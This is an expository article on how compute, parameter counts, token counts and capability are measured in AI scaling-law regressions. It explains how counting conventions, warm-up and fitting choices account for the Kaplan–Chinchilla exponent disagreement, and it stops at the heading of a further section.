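# Measuring Compute, Data and Capability in AI Scaling-Law Regressions

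## What a scaling-law regression estimates

A scaling law is an empirical relation between a machine-learning system's performance and the resources used to develop it. The best-known examples concern large language models, which learn to predict text. Their prediction error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase model size, the amount of training text or computation. A scaling-law regression estimates such a curve from observations that each pair an input, such as computation, with an outcome, such as a test score. It finds the line that passes closest to these observations. Researchers are usually most interested in the line's slope, which is the change in the outcome associated with a given proportional change in the input.

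Laboratories use these slopes to decide how large a model to train. Economists and forecasters use them to estimate how much recent progress came from more computation and how much from better methods, or to guess what the next generation of systems will be able to do. All these uses require measuring the input and the outcome, and neither has a single agreed measure.

### Inputs, outcomes and the 6ND rule

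A language model has N *parameters*, which are adjustable numbers. During training, the developer runs D *tokens* (words or pieces of words) through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. *Training compute*, C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Analysts usually calculate C from N and D, using a rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. The total is about 6 operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND.

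Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP.

Its developers meant it to match the compute budget of an earlier model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³, so the rule's estimate is within about 2 per cent of the intended figure. For Gopher itself, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.04 × 10²³, which is an eighth too low. The rule also leaves out computation that grows with the length of text a model handles at once. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers, caution that the rule may not hold for models with very long inputs.

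The classic outcome measure is *loss*, the model's average prediction error on text. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 14 per cent.

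*Benchmark scores*, the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly, are closer than loss to what most people mean by capability. But a score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a rising straight line fitted to scores eventually predicts impossible values. Researchers usually avoid this by converting the score to *log-odds*, the logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, which has no upper or lower limit. An increase from 50 to 73 per cent is about as large in log-odds as an increase from 73 to 88 per cent.

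### The power law and its slope

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed a power law in each input so long as the other inputs were not holding the model back. For an input X, which may be parameters, tokens or compute,

$$L = a X^{-k}$$

where the regression estimates the constants a and k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\ln L = \ln a - k \ln X$$

which is a straight line with slope −k. They estimated k at about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute, the last on the assumption that the developer spends the compute in the best way. In words, 1 per cent more compute goes with a loss about 0.05 per cent lower. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89.

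Because these slopes are so shallow, a small error in one greatly changes the estimate of the compute needed to reduce the loss. If the compute slope is 0.05 and holds indefinitely, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. At 0.06, it takes about a hundred thousand times as much. The constant a matters less because its value depends on how the text is split into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to it.

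The line cannot stay straight for ever, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even in principle. Hoffmann and colleagues, who disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about how to split a budget between parameters and tokens, put a floor into the formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The other two terms are the loss added by having finitely many parameters and by having finite data. Only the loss above E can be a straight line on a log-log plot, so if E is left out, the slope will flatten as the models grow.

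Researchers have not settled how far to trust the formula. Fitting a power law is the convention, and 45 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed did so. Yet nobody has a satisfactory account of why cross-entropy loss should follow a power law, which *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) tries to explain. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the exponents need not be universal, and the power-law form may be an artefact of fits that allowed too few alternatives. It seems safest to treat the law as a good summary only of the range over which someone has checked it.

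For benchmark scores, the straight line relates the log-odds of the score to the logarithm of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted such a line to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in log-odds. In scores corrected for guessing, that is a rise from 50 to 69 per cent, or from 80 to 90 per cent.

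### What one observation is

Regressions that look alike as equations can have very different things in the rows of the data table.

In a controlled experiment, each row is a training run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They varied the scale and otherwise kept to one *training recipe*, meaning the architecture, data mix, optimiser and settings. A developer can use a slope from such data to estimate how far the loss will fall if they train the same kind of model on a larger budget.

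The regression by Mertens and colleagues covers published models that many developers released between late 2022 and early 2025. No experimenter assigned these models their compute, so the slope describes how models with more compute differ from models with less. Those with more may also come from richer laboratories, have later release dates, or use better data. A *confounder* is a factor, with calendar time a prominent example, that affects both the input and the outcome, so the two can move together even if neither causes the other.

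One partial remedy is *fixed effects*: a separate intercept for each developer or period, which removes whatever is constant within that group. The equation of Mertens and colleagues has both:

$$\text{log-odds}_i = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C_i + \text{period}_t + \text{developer}_j + \varepsilon_i$$

The subscript i marks the model, and ε is the residual, the part of the model's score that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. A company's lasting advantage no longer affects β, nor does an improvement that everyone shared in a given period. Large differences remain between models from the same company. Among the main developers, with both sets of fixed effects included, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency at turning compute into score was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

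A row of data can also represent one laboratory, or the whole industry, in a given year. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use 27 laboratory-years from four companies to study whether an AI company can replace computing power with researchers. Their regression includes no capability score. Its slope is an *elasticity of substitution*, or how strongly the ratio of research compute to staff responds when wages rise relative to the price of compute.

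The slope is 0.05 in Kaplan and colleagues, where it measures a percentage fall in loss; 0.79 in Mertens and colleagues, where it measures an addition to log-odds; and 2.58 in the baseline model of Whitfill and Wu, where it measures a change in a ratio of inputs. All three are coefficients on logarithmic inputs, but converting their units would not make them interchangeable, because the regressions also hold different things constant.

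Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that estimates of a slope can differ even when the formula, input and outcome are the same. The exponent on data, β in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated it at about 0.04 across published models. Doubling the data shrinks the data penalty by 23 per cent under the experimental estimate and 3 per cent under the other.

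Whitfill's explanation is that laboratories choose their scale after seeing, in small trials, how good their algorithms are. A laboratory with excellent algorithms may use less data, in which case the regression underestimates the effect of data and overestimates the effect of time. His rough first estimate is that this could overstate *algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed level of capability, about ninefold. He adds that the two estimates could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Under either explanation, applying the 0.37 to published models, or the 0.04 to a planned training run, would give badly wrong results.

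No single slope applies to all published models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted separate lines to twelve *model families*, sets of models of different sizes that share a recipe. Within each family, a general capability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the gain from ten times the compute ranged from 0.13 points in the OPT family to 0.58 in CodeLlama. Mertens and colleagues, who looked only at major developers, found a gain of 1.10 log-odds for the smaller half of the models and 0.47 for the larger half. A slope fitted to pooled data averages over these differences and may not describe any family in the sample.

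### Prediction and causation

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes two uses of the same statistical tools. Prediction estimates the outcome for a new case from its observable features. Explanation, in her sense, tests a causal claim that changing an input would change the outcome by a given amount.

Forecasting and estimating a causal effect call for different models because they differ in how much bias is acceptable. Prediction error has three parts: noise that no model can remove, bias from using the wrong formula, and variance from estimating the formula on a limited sample. A forecaster wants the total to be small and can accept a little more bias in return for much less variance. Shmueli shows that a "wrong" model can therefore sometimes predict better than the correct one. Someone estimating a causal effect cannot make that trade, because a biased slope misstates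 the effect.

A *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for one that can't be observed, can forecast very well even when its slope has no causal meaning. For example, a model's release date predicts its score fairly well, but delaying the release of a finished model by a year would not improve it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) summarises evidence from Owen (2024) that training compute alone predicts benchmark performance only moderately well. Developers of proprietary models also often keep their training compute secret. Ruan and colleagues took the scores of 77 models on eight common benchmarks and extracted the few combinations of scores that account for most of the variation, the first of which accounts for nearly 80 per cent. They put these combinations on the horizontal axis instead of compute, as a surrogate for scale. Using a line fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5,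 they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on tasks in which a model acts as an agent over many steps.

The surrogate is expressed in compute-like units, as the FLOP that a Llama-2 model would need to achieve the same benchmark scores. This is convenient and sufficient for forecasting, but Llama-2-equivalent FLOP is not an input that developers can buy. If a developer raised a model's benchmark scores by training it on similar questions, its Llama-2-equivalent FLOP would increase, but there is little reason to expect its performance as an agent to improve accordingly.

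The dependence can also run the other way, when the capability score is a proxy for the input. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examines capability scores that earlier researchers extracted from benchmark results by factor analysis, which is related to the method above. Some of these scores appear to be proxies for model size. Regressing such a score on compute would partly relate size to itself, which would make the fit excellent.

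### Four kinds of validity

Ideally, researchers would measure the causal effect of a change to a frontier model by training many such models with the change and many without it, then comparing the averages. Nobody can afford this. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) treat cheaper designs as approximations to this experiment and examine where each can go wrong. They group the problems under four headings borrowed from the social sciences, and a measure of an input can fail under any of them.

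*Statistical validity* concerns whether an estimate from a finite, noisy sample is close to the true value. This is hard to achieve for research compute, because figures exist for so few laboratories and years. Whitfill and Wu estimate a slope of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 by the usual method and 0.66 by simulation. Even the larger standard error may be too small, because the data have only 27 rows from four companies.

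More rows would not remove *measurement error*, the gap between the recorded value of an input and the true one. Random error usually flattens a slope, because it scatters the points sideways without moving them up or down. An error of the same percentage for every model doesn't change a slope in logarithms, because it shifts every point by the same distance. A percentage error that grows or shrinks with scale does change the slope. The 6ND rule's shortfall of an eighth on Gopher is tolerable by itself because it is small compared with the range of compute across models. In the sample of Mertens and colleagues, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th. A shortfall mainly on the largest models would be more worrying.

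Even a reliable estimate lacks *internal validity* if it reflects only an association and not a causal effect. The estimated effect of training compute across published models is vulnerable to confounding and to *selection bias*, which arises from how observations enter the sample. König and colleagues cite evidence that some laboratories privately try many variants of a model on a benchmark and publish only the best score. A laboratory with a large compute budget can presumably run more of these trials, in which case the slope on compute includes some of the gain from reporting only the best result. Observational data alone cannot show whether such a problem is present; that requires an experiment or outside knowledge of how the data were produced.

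*External validity* is the extent to which an effect that is real for one recipe also holds for the recipe that matters. Token counts are weak here because, according to several studies that König and colleagues review, scaling laws in parameters and tokens hold only while the composition of the training text stays the same. A trillion tokens of one mix is therefore not the same quantity of input as a trillion of another. Scaling laws can also fail to hold at larger scales. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test of the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on runs held back from the fit, in which the predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-back runs widened. However, König and colleagues mention a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of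 the compute. A developer cannot tell from small runs which of these cases applies without training the larger model.

*Construct validity* is about whether the measured quantity captures what the question was about. König and colleagues apply the term only to substitutes that a researcher adopts to save money, and set aside whether the original measure was a good one. That distinction is hard to maintain for inputs, because they so often enter a regression through a substitute. Training compute is a reasonable measure of the computation behind a model's answers only when the model answers straight away. Reasoning models first work through long intermediate text, which takes computation that 6ND does not count. Mertens and colleagues therefore excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1. When they put these models back, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though training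 compute remained the largest factor.

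## Counting parameters and operations in training experiments

Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both asked how a developer should divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained many models, found the model size N* with the lowest loss at each budget C, and fitted a power law:

$$N^* \propto C^{a}$$

Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at about 0.50. Since C ≈ 6ND, if the best number of parameters grows as C^a, the best number of tokens grows as C^(1 − a). Kaplan's estimate implies that a developer with 1,000 times more compute should train a model about 155 times as large on about 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's implies that both should grow about 32 times.

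The first estimate influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues then showed that Chinchilla, with fewer parameters and more training text, outperformed larger models that had used similar compute. They suspected that Kaplan and colleagues' error came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each step of training. Later work traces much of the gap between the estimates to which parameters Kaplan and colleagues counted.

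### Deriving the gap from the parameter count

The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies a value for a. On a fixed budget, a developer who adds 1 per cent to the parameters must give up about 1 per cent of the tokens. At the best split the effects of these two changes on the loss cancel, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/6N and solving for N gives

$$N^* \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

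If α and β are equal, a is exactly 0.5. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published give 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found an error in how those constants were fitted, and its own constants give 0.51.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, start from this formula and ask what exponent Hoffmann and colleagues would have found if they had counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues did. Hoffmann and colleagues counted *embeddings* as parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues did not. Embeddings are a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to turn incoming text into numbers.

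Pearce and Song first work out how many parameters this omits. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, represents each token by d numbers, where d is the model's width. With l layers, it has about 12ld² parameters in those layers. The embeddings add vd more, where v is the size of the vocabulary. If designers widen and deepen their larger models in proportion, the layers grow as the cube of d, while the embeddings grow only in line with d. The embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of everything else:

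$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{non-emb}} + \omega\, N_{\text{non-emb}}^{1/3}$$

Fitting this to the model sizes in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gives ω ≈ 47,491. When Pearce and Song also fitted the exponent, they got 0.34, so the cube root seems a fair description.

Next they rewrite the loss formula in non-embedding units. Only the parameter term changes, because the number of tokens is the same under either way of counting parameters. They then recompute the model size that minimises the loss at each compute budget. This size no longer follows a power law, because the exponent depends on the size of the model. The table gives the exponent their equation implies at several sizes, using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues.

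| Non-embedding parameters | Embeddings as a share of all parameters | Local exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 70 billion | 0.3% | 0.51 |

The exponent is too high at small sizes because leaving out the embeddings makes small models look far smaller than they are but hardly affects large ones. When non-embedding parameters grow tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million, the total grows only 3.5 times. Compute is calculated from the same count, so its growth is overstated by the same factor. This adds an equal amount to the logarithmic growth of parameters (N) and compute (C). Since N grows more slowly than C, the addition raises the ratio of N's logarithmic growth to C's, which is the exponent.

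As a last step, Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models across roughly the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. They then fitted a single power law to the best model at each budget. The exponent was 0.78 with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and 0.74 with the original ones, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. So a true exponent of about one half would have produced something close to their result.

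They also trained five real models with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The models are tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time, but the results show that the counting rule alone can produce the gap. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) also reproduces the gap in two-layer models by switching between the two counts.

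The simulation gives 0.78, which is higher than the figure it was meant to reproduce. If anything, it accounts for more than the gap between the two original studies, although they also differed in their data, tokenisers and optimisation.

### Last-layer compute, warm-up and tuning

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) imitated Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and then removed the differences one at a time, in more than 900 training runs on 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They tried to reproduce an exponent of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues had found this value in their raw data, then lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). Porian, Wortsman and colleagues got 0.84 on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

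Porian and colleagues' first correction was to include the *head*, the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left out both the head and the embeddings, possibly because the two shared one table in their models. Looking up a row in a table takes almost no computation, but the head has to multiply by the whole table for every token. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the smallest of Porian and colleagues' models has 0.33 million parameters, although 5.17 million take part in multiplications. For the largest model, the rule includes 826 million of 902 million. Including the head lowered the exponent to 0.71.

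The second correction is to the *warm-up*, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For small models, this was at least as long as the best training run. They had to process extra text to finish the warm-up, which raised the number of tokens that seemed optimal at small budgets. As budgets grew, the optimal number of tokens therefore seemed to rise slowly, and most of the added compute seemed to belong in parameters. Porian and colleagues used a shorter warm-up, proportional to model size, and got an exponent of 0.60.

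They then tested Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation by making the learning rate decay over exactly the length of each run. This moved the exponent only to 0.57.

Finally, they tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. With Kaplan and colleagues' batches of about half a million tokens, the best small models received only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. With smaller batches and matching learning rates, the exponent was 0.50. These runs did not decay the learning rate, so the 0.50 should be compared with the 0.60 found before the test of learning-rate decay. On RefinedWeb, counting the head's operations lowered the exponent by about 0.13, and the changes to the warm-up and the optimiser settings lowered it by about 0.10 each.

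Both teams put the true exponent near one half, find a counting error in the earlier work that matters most in small models, and reject learning-rate decay as the main cause. Pearce and Song found 0.49 both with a single run per model without learning-rate decay and with the more compute-intensive procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues.

Pearce and Song describe the counting error in terms of embeddings, and Porian and colleagues in terms of the head, but when the embeddings and the head share a table, adding back either one adds the same v × d parameters. They do disagree about how much the count explains. It explains the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 in Pearce and Song's simulation, but well under half of a larger gap, between 0.50 and 0.84, in Porian and colleagues' experiments.

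Their different starting points explain some of this. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old count and the old warm-up, they got 0.72, almost exactly the adjusted figure that Pearce and Song tried to explain. Porian and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to both the count and the warm-up, whereas Pearce and Song do not consider the warm-up. Pearce and Song's simulation also includes models with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters. Embeddings make up nearly all the parameters in these models, so including them may give the count more influence than it had in practice.

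Porian and colleagues probably give the better estimates of the shares, because their compute budgets roughly match those of Kaplan and colleagues and are about 1,000 times those in Pearce and Song's experiments. The shares are still approximate, because they depend on the order of the corrections. Li and colleagues also object that the power laws are based on only 16 training runs, with losses interpolated between saved copies of each model.

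### Which counting rules bend the slope

A constant factor in the compute count affects only the intercept. In *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), the loss figures come from groups of five models, and the exponent is the same whether one counts the compute of one model or all five. But if a counting rule records mC^(1+δ) when the true compute is C, the estimated slope is the true slope divided by 1 + δ. The nine models in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) show how large this effect can be. From the smallest model to the largest, total parameters grow 57-fold, from 46 million to 2.6 billion, while non-embedding parameters grow 333-fold, from 7 million to 2.4 billion. The loss falls by the same amount under either count, so a line drawn from the first model to the last is about 30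 per cent shallower when plotted against non-embedding parameters than against total parameters.

The rules in common use differ as follows.

| Rule | What it counts | Effect on a regression |
|---|---|---|
| Non-embedding | Layers without head or embeddings | Misses 94% of N at 5 million parameters and 8% at 902 million, so it bends the slope |
| Linear layers | Layers and head | Close to the operations performed, apart from attention |
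| Total | Layers, head and embeddings | Same as the row above if head and embeddings share a table; otherwise overstates the operations of small models |
| With attention | Linear layers plus the cost of relating tokens to one another | Adds 10 to 21% in Porian and colleagues' models, which is mostly a shift |
| All experts | Every parameter of a mixture-of-experts model, active or not | A shift if the active share is constant; otherwise bends the slope |

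The 6ND rule omits *attention*, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. In Porian and colleagues' models, including it raised the operation count by 11 per cent at the smallest size, 21 per cent in the middle and 10 per cent at the largest. Because it changed the count by a nearly constant factor, the exponents hardly changed. But when they extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, the small remaining difference made the predicted best model about 16 billion parameters larger.

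Attention accounts for a larger share of the operations when inputs are longer. It takes about n/12d times as many operations as the rest of a layer, where n is the number of tokens the model handles at once and d is its width. Porian and colleagues used an n of 2,048. In a model of width 8,192 trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens, attention would take a third more operations than the rest of the layers, and 6ND would miss more than half of the total. Using 6ND to compare such a model with older ones would distort the slope, because developers have lengthened inputs while also increasing scale.

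A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Only the active parameters, those that a given token passes through, should be counted in 6ND, because the others are not used in the arithmetic for that token. The inactive parameters can still help the model, however. Li and colleagues describe a scaling law by Clark and colleagues in which the loss depends on both the size of the base model and the number of experts, with an interaction between them and diminishing returns once there are many experts. A single parameter count may therefore not be enough to describe these models. If larger models are also sparser, the slope depends on which parameter count is used. For example, if total parameters rise 1,000-fold while active parameters rise 100-fold, the slope measured on the active count will be 1.5 times the slope measured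 on the total.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) compares three rules for counting parameters on a single dataset and architecture, a language model whose units communicate in pulses. The exponent a is 0.75 with non-embedding parameters, 0.62 with the parameters used in matrix multiplications and 0.56 with all parameters. Changing only the counting rule therefore reproduces most of the historical disagreement. All three rules fit equally well, with an R² of about 0.996, so researchers cannot use the quality of the fit to determine which rule is right.

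Pearce and Song recommend that everyone report total parameters and total compute, arguing that embeddings hold meaningful information about language and so contribute to what a model can do. This is a good reason to include embeddings in N but a weaker reason to include them in C, because looking up a row takes almost no computation. For a regression on compute, it seems better to count the multiplications, including those in the head but leaving out the look-up table, and to state N separately. Hoffmann and colleagues were not consistent. According to Porian and colleagues, Hoffmann's team included attention in two of its three methods, and in the third appears to have ignored attention and added the embeddings.

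Whether to count embedding parameters hardly matters for the largest models, where they make up a fraction of a per cent of the total, but it does matter when researchers fit a line to small experiments and extend it to large ones.

### The irreducible loss

Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed about how fast loss falls as compute grows. Before adjusting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues had an exponent of 0.057. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies αβ/(α+β), which is 0.155 with their own constants and 0.178 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. Most of this difference comes from E, the irreducible loss. The larger exponents describe how fast L − E falls, and the smaller one describes L itself. If L − E follows a power law with exponent γ, the slope of the whole loss on a log-log plot is

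$$\gamma \times \frac{L-E}{L}$$

With Besiroglu and colleagues' values of γ = 0.178 and E = 1.82, the apparent slope is 0.07 at a loss of 3 and 0.016 at a loss of 2. Without E, the estimated slope therefore depends on the losses of the models in the sample. Pearce and Song checked this by simulation. Starting from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but with small models, non-embedding compute and no E, they got slopes of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from 0.057.

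Barkeshli and colleagues, who fit loss against parameters and data separately, warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Porian and colleagues included a floor when they fitted loss against compute in their tuned runs and got an exponent of about 0.1, twice what Kaplan and colleagues found.

The larger exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor, so it is no reason for optimism about future models. Without a floor, the fitted loss falls towards zero as compute grows, so at large enough compute the regression with the smaller exponent predicts the lower loss.

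Studies that include E also disagree. Porian and colleagues' exponent of 0.1 is well below the 0.155 and 0.178 implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Nobody observes E directly, so the regression has to estimate it together with the exponent. Over a limited range, a high E with a steep slope can fit almost as well as a low E with a shallow slope. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate E at 1.69 and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82, from the same experiments. Ferbach and colleagues fit two power-law terms above E, so no single exponent describes the curve.

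### Choosing the runs and fitting the curve

If the true relation is curved, the exponent depends on which runs go into the regression. In the spiking-model paper, removing one group of runs at a time gave exponents for total parameters from 0.53 to 0.62. That range is 0.09 wide, compared with 0.23 for the whole historical gap between 0.50 and 0.73. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports 0.52 for parameters and 0.48 for tokens, after excluding the 80 points with the highest loss. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped five runs that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. Exclusions like these are often sensible, since badly unbalanced runs provide little information about the best balance, but they are choices that readers need to know about.

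The method of finding the best size can also introduce error. In the most common method, IsoFLOP, a researcher trains models of several sizes on the same compute budget and plots the loss against the logarithm of N. The plot is roughly a parabola near its lowest point, so the researcher fits a parabola and takes its minimum as N* for that budget. Repeating this for several budgets gives the points used to fit the power law. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that these parabola fits are systematically biased. A parabola is symmetric about its minimum, but the loss formula gives a symmetric curve only if α and β are equal. Otherwise, the fitted minimum lies to one side of the true one. If the sizes cover the same range around the optimum at every budget, N* is off by a constant factor, which changes only the power law's intercept. If the range shifts relative to the optimum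 as budgets grow, the exponent changes too.

Hoffmann and colleagues used this method and another that follows models of fixed size through training. Both gave exponents near one half. Their third method fitted the full loss formula to all runs at once and gave a lower exponent, 0.454. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate this third fit.

They did not have the data. Hoffmann and colleagues had published a chart in which each dot's position gave the model size and compute of a run, and its colour gave the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues read the positions and colours out of the image file and recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs, 240 of which they used. They followed the published fitting procedure and minimised the *Huber loss*, a measure of misfit that gives outliers less weight than squared error does. The resulting constants differed a good deal from the published ones:

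$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues had 0.339 for the exponent on parameters and 0.285 for the exponent on data.

Two mistakes explain the difference. In the body of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. They also averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. This made the loss values so small that the optimiser stopped before it reached the minimum, as one of the lead authors later confirmed.

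The published confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 should have raised doubts. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. When Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data to measure the uncertainty, the optimiser also stopped early, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values.

The errors were large enough to matter in practice. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants imply about 20, in line with the other two methods. The replication therefore supports the advice the paper is known for, although it discredits constants that many later researchers borrowed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbs the original analysis in various ways and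 also concludes that the advice is robust.

The individual constants remain uncertain. The coefficient of 2,085 on the data term has a standard error of 1,293, and reading losses from colours limits their precision to about 0.01. The ratio that sets a is estimated much more precisely, at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. The corrected exponent of 0.366 matches the experimental value of about 0.37 that Whitfill compared with the 0.04 from published models.

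### What published papers leave out

Most papers provide less than a chart with coloured dots. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 17 included their models' scores or the models themselves, and 19 included analysis code. Without at least one of these, outsiders could not have found the mistakes that Besiroglu and colleagues found.

Fifteen of the 51 papers did not explain how they counted parameters or operations, so a reader cannot tell whether an exponent of 0.7 in one of them reflects the models or the omission of embeddings from the count. Twenty-three did not describe how they fitted the curve, and 22 did not describe how they evaluated their models. Many did not state how many data points they used. Most of those that did used fewer than 50, and one used only four. Only 13 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion,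 where the counting rule makes the most difference.

Li and colleagues propose a checklist for authors. For comparing exponents across papers, the most useful items would be the definitions of N and C, the runs left out, the full equation including any floor, and the raw losses. With the raw losses, anyone could change the other choices and see the effect. A strict comparison of slopes would have to exclude many of the papers, and one can't assume that their errors cancel out.

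### A coupled loss formula

Researchers have recently questioned the loss formula itself. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, parameters and data contribute separate terms, so doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two sets of training runs, one with 404 combinations of model size and data and one of their own with 134. They found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects added up. They therefore add one exponent, k:

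$$L = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

When k = 1, this is the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. For any other value of k, the benefit of more data depends on model size, as in an earlier formula by Kaplan and colleagues.

The new formula predicts loss more accurately, most clearly for runs with very unbalanced amounts of parameters and data. On the larger set, the average error for models bigger than any used in the fit fell from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent of the loss. If the slope of loss on compute is 0.05, a 1.5 per cent error in loss is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about a third.

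The evidence is mixed for runs well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, the case that matters most to a laboratory planning its largest model. The newer formula reduced the error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on the team's own set, which has only three such runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on the other, which has seven. Its advantage was much greater when the team fitted both formulas to a low-compute selection of runs, made up of small models with varying data and short runs with varying model size. With that selection, the newer formula's error on the larger set was 1.5 per cent, against 9.8 for the older formula.

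Raising the bracket to a power does not change which N and D minimise it, so a is still β/(α + β) and the dispute over embeddings is unaffected. But the estimates of α and β change, and so does the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Videau and colleagues find that the gap between the two formulas' recommendations grows with scale, reaching 100-fold at the scale of the largest current models. They say their formula follows the measured optimum more closely, though the measurements come from far smaller models.

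The new formula also complicates comparisons between papers. With unlimited data, the loss above the floor falls as N to the power −αk, so an α from this formula must be multiplied by k before it can be compared with an α from Hoffmann and colleagues. Barkeshli and colleagues advise against using the older formula to find the best model size. They had more success predicting losses with a small neural network, which has no α or β to compare. A developer who only wants to choose N and D can use such a network, but an economist who wants a slope to put into another model still needs a formula, and will have to state which one the slope came from and how its author counted parameters and operations.

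## Estimating the training compute of published models

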